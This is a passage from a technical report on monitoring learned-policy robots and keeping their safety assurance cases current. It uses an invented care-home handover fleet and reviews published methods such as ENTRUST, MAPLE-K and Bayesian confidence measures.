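| Logistic regression fitted to joint data | 0.129 | 0.079 |

The product nearly halved the error for the car but made almost no difference for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression did at least as well in both cases, but it needs data from both monitors running together. Even an error of 0.079 is far too large to confirm a limit of 1 in 1,000. The operator could still use the combined figure to decide when to slow the robots down. A low figure does not mean that harm is likely, because a robot can break an assumption without hurting anyone.

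### How a monitor can miss the problem

Unreported harm can make the betting test fail. If the test relies on staff reports and staff record only half the hard contacts, a true rate of 3 in 1,000 appears as 1.5 in 1,000. At that rate the score shrinks on average, and the alarm may never sound. The operator can estimate how much harm goes unreported by checking a random sample of videos and comparing the robot's log with the home's records of bruises and falls.

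A new release can make a monitor misleading even if nothing changes in the homes, because version 13's uncertainty scores may be on a different scale from version 12's. The monitor may then immediately raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Building a new comparison set from version 13's first day fixes the scale, but if version 13 was bad from its first handover, the rest of the week will look just like that day and the monitor will miss the problem. The operator therefore also needs to check the rate of hard contacts against the fixed limit of 1 in 1,000, because this check does not depend on how any version computes its scores.

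Pooled data can hide one bad site. Suppose the fifty robots work in ten homes, five in each. Nine homes have 0.5 hard contacts per 1,000 handovers, and the tenth has 5. The fleet's rate would be 0.95 per 1,000, just within the limit. A separate monitor for each home would detect the problem, but keeping the total false-alarm probability at 5% means raising each home's alarm threshold from 20 to 200. At 200 handovers a day, the tenth home's score would take just over a week to reach that threshold. The operator should carry that score over from one release to the next, because the limit at that home applies to every version.

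A falling number of interventions may mean that people have learned to avoid the robot. Residents may stop reaching for a glass until the arm is completely still, or ask a nurse for their water. At 3 drops per 1,000 handovers, the fleet drops about six objects a day. If the resident with the tremor receives ten handovers a day and one of them usually ends in a drop, the total falls by a sixth, to five, when repeated failures lead her to stop using the robot. The operator should count requests, refusals and handovers for each resident, and ask those who stop using the robot why.

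Staff may also stop responding to alarms. By the earlier estimate, an uncertainty score would raise about 380 false alarms a day. More than 98% of its alarms would be false even if it caught every drop, so a nurse busy giving medicines would have good reason to ignore them. Such a score is better suited to triggering an automatic response, such as keeping the gripper closed for another second. Alarms that call a person should be few, and each should identify the robot, the likely cause and the action required. The operator can also measure how long staff take to respond and treat a growing delay as a fault in the monitoring.

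### What public incidents can tell an operator

Useful field data on robots with learned behavior working among people are hard to find. The fleet experiments measured completed tasks, and the public incidents from 2026 are known mainly from short videos and press reports.

The Hungarian news report *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (Mandiner, 2026) describes a humanoid that kicked a small child in the stomach during a martial-arts display in Xinjiang, China. Local press reported no serious injury. In September, according to the Romanian report *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (Adevărul, 2026), a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration, knocking the remote control out of his hand without hurting him. The Romanian report also describes a customer pushing a humanoid in a shop in Saratov, Russia. The robot then moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff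 stopped it. Adevărul notes that the movements could have come from its programming, a reaction to contact or a remote operator.

None of these accounts shows that a learned policy was at fault, or that the robot had changed since its release. They also omit how many hours the robots had worked and how many people had come near them, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these accounts. The small number of reports could mean that incidents are rare or that few people report them.

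To explain why a robot kicked a child, an investigator would need a log that records whether a person, a fixed program or a learned policy was in control, which version was running, what it commanded and whether a safeguard changed the command. To estimate how often this happens, the investigator would also need the number of similar encounters that ended well. Keeping the child out of reach would have prevented the first kick, which no monitor that waits for failures could have done.

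### From a slower arm to withdrawal

The operator should decide on the responses before the first alarm, when nobody is under pressure to keep the robots running. For the invented fleet, they might be:

| What the operator finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs, but normal errors | Widen the clearance there and label more handovers |
| The fleet's hard-contact score reaches 5 | Slow the arms, review the videos and keep staff nearby |
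| One home's score reaches its alarm level | Suspend handovers in that home |
| The fleet's score reaches 20 | Return to the previous version, or suspend all handovers if the release is not the cause |
| One severe injury, or a safeguard that fails to act | Withdraw every robot with the same safeguard |

A score of 5 is weaker evidence than 20, since up to one in five acceptable versions could reach it, but it justifies a minor precaution. A running score is unnecessary for the last row, because if the rate of blows to the head were exactly 1 in a million handovers, the chance of even one in a given week would be only 1.4%.

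The response to a problem also has to fit its cause. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran separate monitors on the camera images and position estimates of a simulated aircraft that steered itself along a runway. When they made the camera noisy, the squared error of the position estimates rose from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the camera reduced the error to 0.175, while general retraining reduced it only to 0.549. When they moved the aircraft to a new airport, the error rose to 0.771. Retraining with extra weight on recent images reduced it to 0.225, but replacing the camera left it at 0.759.

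They also compared repairs prompted by an alarm with maintenance at fixed intervals. The alarm-prompted repairs prevented every crash in 1,000 simulated steps, while scheduled maintenance allowed about four to six crashes on average, even when it was twice as frequent as the shifts. A care-home operator would find it harder to diagnose the cause of an alarm, because residents' habits can change at the same time as the camera and the policy.

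Withdrawing the robots also carries risks. If the whole fleet stops, somebody has to bring residents 2,000 objects a day, many of them drinks, and residents who wait too long for water may become dehydrated. The home needs enough staff to cover for the robots at short notice, or the operator will be reluctant to stop them when the alarm sounds.

Once the hard-contact score reaches 20, the alarm remains valid even if the score later falls, because the 5% limit applies to the highest value the score ever reaches. The operator should find the cause, test the repair and start a new score before the robots hand out drinks again.

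## Keeping the assurance case up to date

When an alarm stops the robots, the operator has to work out which parts of the safety claim the evidence no longer supports. This is hard to do from a folder of old test reports because, even if every report is accurate, somebody has to remember that one test used the old gripper and another took place in an unusually bright dining room. It is safer to record these conditions on the day of the test.

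### A record for each piece of evidence

For version 12's 1,000 test handovers in the invented fleet, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim it supports | Fewer than 1 drop in 100 handovers |
| Result | 3 drops in 1,000 handovers, so at most 0.77% at 95% confidence |
| Robot version | Policy 12, gripper A, wrist-sensor software 4 |
| Operating domain | Seated residents, dining rooms, cold drinks in plastic tumblers |
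| Assumptions | The residents in the test resemble those the fleet serves, and staff recognise a drop |
| Monitors | A running score for drops, and a second person's labels on a random sample of videos |
| End of validity | A new policy or gripper, an alarm from a monitor, or 12 months |

When one of the conditions in the last row occurs, the operator withdraws the evidence from the claim but keeps the record, because a replay argument for a later version may depend on the result. If no other evidence supports the claim, the operator must also withdraw the claim and restrict handovers until someone has tested again. The 12-month limit covers slow changes that no monitor tracks, such as gripper wear.

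The two monitors in the table check the drop rate and the labels, but not whether the residents still resemble those in the test. Gaps like this are common when engineers choose monitors based on the data they already have. Hawkins and Ryan propose analysing the safety case instead to find out what the robot needs to monitor. For the fleet, that might mean recording how many residents use a wheelchair or have a tremor, which no log of arm movements would contain.

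### Which evidence a change affects

One change can invalidate evidence in several places. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect" and notes that standards require people to revise safety cases but offer little advice on how to do it.

The next table shows how three changes affect five pieces of evidence. It assumes that the fleet's person detector is a separate network that the weekly retraining does not change. Evidence marked "stands" needs no new work, evidence marked "recheck" may need only a short test or review, and evidence marked "falls" cannot support the claim until somebody replaces it.

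| Evidence | Retrained policy | New gripper | New care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force-limit test | Stands, if the test covered every pose and speed that the limiter permits | Falls, because mass and shape affect the force of contact | Recheck, because frailer residents may need a lower limit |
| Person-detection bound | Recheck, because the robot may approach from new angles | Recheck, because the gripper may block part of the camera's view | Falls, because the rooms, light and walking frames differ from the calibration data |
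| Handover failure rate | Falls as a direct measurement, but may help in a replay argument | Falls, because grip and release have changed | Recheck, because the residents may hold a tumbler differently |
| Help-request threshold | Falls, because the confidence scores may be on a new scale | Recheck, because the wrist camera sees the gripper, which may shift the scores | Falls, because residents ask for different things in different words |
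| Staff training | Stands, if stopping the robot and reporting faults work as before | Recheck, because freeing a trapped hand may work differently | Falls, because the staff there have not had it |

Changes often happen together. A new gripper usually requires a retrained policy, so the operator has to take the worse result from the first two columns in each row. In that case, none of the five items stands and three fall.

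The person-detection row shows how easy it is to miss a dependency. Retraining the policy can change the detector's errors, because a new policy changes where the robot goes and how people react to it. An engineer might not list the policy among the things the detector's error bound depends on, because the detector's software and cameras stay the same after retraining.

Until evidence is rechecked, the operator needs a default rule for whether to rely on it. For blows and hard contacts, it makes sense to treat the evidence as no longer valid. For spills of cold water, the robots could keep working with staff nearby.

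### From a document to a tree that a computer can search

Most tools for this work store the assurance case as a tree in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). The main claim is at the top, smaller claims branch below it, and evidence is at the ends of the branches. Engineers attach assumptions and descriptions of the operating domain to the claims that need them.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Habli and Pai (2015) proposed connecting an assurance case to operational data. They used an example from aviation and left most of the formal details to later work. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides based on the paper, Habli describes a cycle in which engineers identify the doubts in a case, monitor data related to them, analyse the results and respond. He gives two sample rules. If air traffic becomes denser than the case assumes, the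 computer removes the branches that rely on that assumption. If confidence in a branch falls below a threshold, the computer creates an urgent task for an engineer.

The slides also show pages from an aircraft handbook before and after pilots wrote their own notes on them. Nurses would probably do the same with a robot's instructions, and the official case would then describe a procedure nobody follows. Habli quotes the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

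*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that completes part of the assurance case while the system runs. The main example is an underwater vehicle that had to take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres, using no more than 120 joules. If a sensor slowed down or failed, the vehicle could change its speed or switch sensors on and off. If it found no suitable combination of speed and sensors within two seconds, it had to stop.

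Before deployment, engineers could verify that the controller never got stuck and that the stop always worked. Whether the vehicle would meet its measurement and energy limits depended on how the sensors performed at sea, so the engineers left gaps in the assurance case for that evidence. After each change in the sensors, the vehicle's computer updated a probabilistic model, searched for settings that met the limits, and filled the gaps with the calculation.

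The last two of ENTRUST's seven stages, adapting the system and completing the case, ran automatically. People wrote the partial argument, assembled the controller and deployed the system, and they used software tools to build and check the models. The method assumes that the underlying vehicle and its requirements are correct. The adaptation changed a speed and a few switches, which are far easier to model than a retrained VLA.

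### Finding and repairing the affected branches

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) studied how to find invalid evidence. Their example was a factory vehicle that brakes when a learned vision system detects an obstacle. The safety case treated a false detection as harmless because the vehicle would stop. That is true only if any vehicle behind it keeps far enough back to brake in time.

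They wrote this assumption as a formula and attached tags such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If a factory brought in heavier vehicles with longer braking distances, an engineer could search for the tag, enter the new distance and see whether the formula still held. Their prototype displayed the tree and highlighted invalid evidence in red. People still had to write the formulas and choose the tags, and a search would miss any dependency they had not tagged.

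Updating an assurance case after a change can involve three levels of difficulty. If all the evidence remains valid, engineers only update the stored values. If some evidence is no longer valid, they may be able to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the change requires a different argument, a person probably has to rewrite it.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024), the computer also reran the tools that produce evidence. The example was a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving. The researchers wrote the argument as logical rules, so the computer could establish the top claim only after establishing every claim below it.

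The researchers then changed the car's requirements. The computer had to re-establish the four claims that depended directly on those requirements. It had to re-establish five more, which depended on them indirectly, only if the results for the first four changed. This could save a lot of work in a large case. But engineers still wrote and validated the rules by hand, the demonstration connected only one testing tool, and the researchers did not establish how confident people should be in each claim. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, similarly traced changes in engineering documents through to the assurance case of an underwater vehicle.

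In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) went on to regenerate the argument itself. They modelled a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. One program checked the controller's logic, and another calculated the probabilities of events such as entering a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saved changes to the list of properties, a plug-in repeated the probability calculations and wrote a new GSN argument.

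Their plan also covers operation and later updates, with tags for monitors, overdue evidence and the cost of replacing it. So far they have built only the design stage, and they inserted the tags and linked the results of the logic checks by hand. The robot was part of an illustrative scenario, and the controller model they checked for getting stuck had only 209 states in one analysis. An argument that always matches such a model can still be wrong about the robot if, for instance, the robot's radiation sensor has drifted.

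In December 2025, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues wrote in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of dynamic safety cases were still scarce. They apply the idea to collaborative robots, which are closer to the care home than most earlier examples.

### When a count should change the case

Some evidence weakens gradually. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) give a rule for updating an assumed probability. If an event occurred m times in N past missions, engineers expect it about km/N times in the next k missions and change the assurance case only if it occurs more often.

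Suppose the fleet's argument about blows to the head relies on two rates. Residents suddenly stood up in 56 of 56,000 handovers, or 1 in 1,000, and the robot hits at most 1 in 1,000 of those who stand up. The operator expects 14 stand-ups in the next 14,000 handovers but counts 25. The new estimate is

(56 + 25) / (56,000 + 14,000) = 1.16 in 1,000

Multiplying by the second rate gives 1.16 blows per million handovers, which exceeds the claimed limit of one. Denney and colleagues would treat the design as likely unsafe and look for further protection. If the result had risen but stayed below the limit, the operator could improve the protection or accept the extra risk.

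The rule ignores chance. Even if the true rate stays at 1 in 1,000, more than 14 residents will stand up in about 43% of weeks. An operator who used the rule every week would keep revising the case for no reason, so the rule needs a statistical test that allows for repeated checks.

Their software also colours each part of the argument green, orange or red as data arrive. Under a strict rule, one red claim turns the claim above it red. Under a permissive rule, the higher claim does not turn red as long as any claim below it is green. Only the strict rule makes sense for a robot whose force limiter has failed, because good staff training does not compensate for an arm that pushes too hard.

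### Checking a change before the robot makes it

All these methods need a way to decide whether an automatic change is safe. Many self-adaptive systems use a loop called *MAPE-K*, in which software monitors the system, analyses the results, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. RoboSAPIENS, the European project that Larsen and colleagues described, adds a Legitimate step between planning and execution, giving *MAPLE-K*.

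One of its intended uses is a robot that takes laptops apart. In the plan that Larsen and colleagues set out, a screw that will not turn starts the loop:

1. The robot detects the problem from its cameras and other sensors.
2. It uses past and current data to look for the cause.
3. It plans a change, such as a different tool or more force.
4. The Legitimate step tests the plan in simulation.
5. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out and stores the result.

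If the plan fails, engineers may have to update the adaptation software by hand. The other intended uses are a fleet of mobile factory robots, a research ship and a production line where people work beside robots. If a worker on the production line suddenly changed direction, the system would plan new robot movements and simulate them under worst-case conditions.

Sometimes the robot has to experiment to learn what has changed. The ship, for example, may need to steer a zigzag course to collect data for a new model of its motion, which requires plenty of clear water. A care-home robot can run fewer experiments safely. It could test its grip on an empty tumbler over a table, but it could not safely release a glass early to test whether a resident catches it.

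Project papers have since addressed parts of the loop. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described RoboSAPIENS as being in its early phase in July 2025. A month later, according to *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), adding the loop to the mobile robot was still planned. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) covers a robot that unscrews laptop screens. One requirement was that the software must be able to reach the step where it makes a plan, which is necessary but does not show that the plan is safe.

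The Legitimate step is reliable only if its tests are good. *UAMTERS* (2026) points out that researchers have focused more on generating tests for self-adaptive robots than on judging the quality of those tests. It uses *mutation analysis*, in which engineers introduce small faults and count how many the tests detect. In a care home, such faults might include a gripper that opens 0.2 seconds early or a detector that misses people in wheelchairs. Tests that pass these faulty versions should not be used to approve a real change.

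This kind of check works well for a planned change of tool or route, because a simulator can predict most of the effects. A weekly update to a VLA is much harder to check, because the simulator would also have to predict how residents respond. The result of either check should go into the assurance case with its own record, which includes the simulator's version and its assumptions about people.

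### Putting a number on confidence

Reducing the whole assurance case to one number, such as 97% confidence that the fleet is safe, would be convenient. The best-known method is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of claims and evidence in which probabilities describe how each item depends on others.

Suppose the operator is 90% confident that a force limiter works before testing it, and 95% confident that the test rig measures force accurately. On an accurate rig, a working limiter passes 99% of the time and a broken one 5% of the time. A faulty rig always reads too low, so every limiter passes. The limiter passes one test:

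| Confidence that the rig is accurate | Confidence that the limiter works |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% |
| 0% | 90% |

In the last row the test provides no information, so the operator is left with the original 90%. Anyone who saw only that figure might think it came from a reasonably good test.

*Dempster–Shafer theory* can show such ignorance by leaving some belief uncommitted to either "safe" or "unsafe". If the operator's only evidence is the result from the faulty rig, all the belief can stay uncommitted. When two independent pieces of evidence commit 60% and 70% of belief to "safe", the uncommitted part is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, which leaves 88% for "safe". But if both pieces came from the same week's logs, the calculation would count much of the information twice.

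The theory can also go badly wrong when evidence conflicts, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. In a version of his example for the fleet, one investigator is 99% sure that the wrist sensor caused an accident, another is 99% sure that the policy did, and each gives the gripper the remaining 1%. The standard rule discards every combination in which they disagree, which leaves 100% belief that the gripper was to blame.

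In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) assigned a probability to a claim about the system's behaviour instead of to the assurance argument. They tested this on a simulated aircraft that used a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway. The claim was that its nose wheel stayed within 2 metres of the centre line. They calculated the probability that the claim was true using a Bayesian network that followed changes over time and combined the images, the neural network's estimates and the output of a detector for unusual images.

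The simulator provided the aircraft's real position, so the team could check the results. In one test, the sky was overcast, but engineers had trained the neural network only on clear mornings and afternoons. The neural network detected only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centre. The Bayesian network detected 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. It rejected the claim when the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%, a threshold the team chose by engineering judgement to balance safety against stopping too often.

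### What the number can hide

A single confidence figure for a whole assurance case also depends on which claims the case includes. If a case has ten independent claims, each with 99% confidence, the confidence that all ten are true is about 90%. Omitting seven of these claims, and the hazards they cover, raises the figure to about 97%, and nothing in the calculation shows that they are missing.

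Asaadi and colleagues note that earlier methods for measuring confidence in arguments relied on subjective data, which makes them hard to validate objectively. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed such methods in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether a critical system was safe enough to use.

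Supporters can reply that the numbers are useful even if nobody trusts the total. Denney and colleagues say the goal of their risk models is "insight, not numbers". In the force-limiter example, repeating the test on the same rig can never raise confidence above about 99.4%, because the rig might be faulty. If an engineer first confirms that the rig is accurate, two passes raise confidence to 99.97%. The exact figures depend on the operator's guesses, but the advice to check the rig before running more tests is sound.

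*Assurance 2.0*, an approach that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, instead puts the logic of the case first and probability second. The smaller claims must together establish the larger one, and authors have to justify each step. They and their reviewers also search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. They accept the case only when they know of no remaining doubt that would change the decision, and they record the risks they have accepted.

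Evidence must also distinguish a true claim from a false one. On an accurate rig, a working limiter is about 20 times as likely to pass as a broken one. On the faulty rig both always pass, so the result is not evidence that the limiter works, however confident the operator was beforehand. This requirement works well against the misleading 90%, but less well against hazards that no reviewer thinks of. For a learned policy, it is also rarely possible to prove that the tests represent everything the robot will meet.

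The care-home fleet's assurance case should give numbers for claims that the operator can check by counting, such as drops per handover. A percentage for the claim "the fleet is safe" would add little to a list of unresolved doubts, and managers might read the percentage and skip the list.

### Who may approve an automatic change

If the fleet's case had 100 pieces of evidence and each weekly release affected 40 of them, somebody would have to review 40 records a week. At an hour each, that is a full-time job, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything. Some automation is therefore necessary. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest using it for low-impact claims and leaving high-stakes ones to people.

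A second useful distinction is whether the change gives the robot more freedom or less:

| Change to the case | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw evidence or narrow the domain | An alarm ends support for handovers in one home | The computer, immediately, with a later review by a person |
| Replace evidence using a fixed test and pass mark | Fresh calibration data for the help-request threshold | The computer checks the result, and an engineer signs the release |
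| Restore a withdrawn claim | Staff have repaired a faulty wrist sensor | A safety engineer who did not make the repair |
| Change a limit, the domain or the argument | The robots start serving hot soup | A safety engineer and an independent assessor |

The computer must not be able to alter the pass marks or move a change into an easier row. Language models could help write the records, but they should not approve them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people use such models to draft specifications and then check the drafts independently. It also recommends that specifications have version numbers and change along with the model, its data and its operating domain.

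There are reasons to change the argument itself only rarely. Denney and colleagues describe a traditional view that an argument was invalid from the start if it needs an update after operation. Asaadi and colleagues add that arguments exist mainly to convince people, so it makes more sense to revise them between missions than during one. The fleet could update its counts and withdraw evidence at any time, but the argument would change only at a release.

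### What an independent assessor needs to see

An assessor who sees only the current assurance case cannot tell how it has changed. ENTRUST stores every version, so auditors can compare past and present arguments, and human supervisors can endorse major changes before they take effect. For the care-home fleet, the assessor should be able to pick any day in the past year and see which policy each robot ran, which evidence supported it, and how long the robots kept working after a piece of evidence no longer held.

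The assessor also needs the raw data, the failed tests and the candidates that the operator rejected. Without them, the assessor cannot tell a policy that passed once in ten attempts from one that passed the first time. Assumptions that no monitor checks should be listed separately, because nothing will raise an alarm if they stop being true.

Finally, the assessor should test the software that maintains the case. One way is to enter changes with known effects, such as a new gripper or a home with dim corridors, into a copy of the case. If the software withdraws the right evidence in all of 20 such trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 14% at 95% confidence. It takes 59 trials without a mistake to bring that bound below 5%. The trials also have to include indirect effects, such as a retrained policy that changes the errors of an unchanged person detector.
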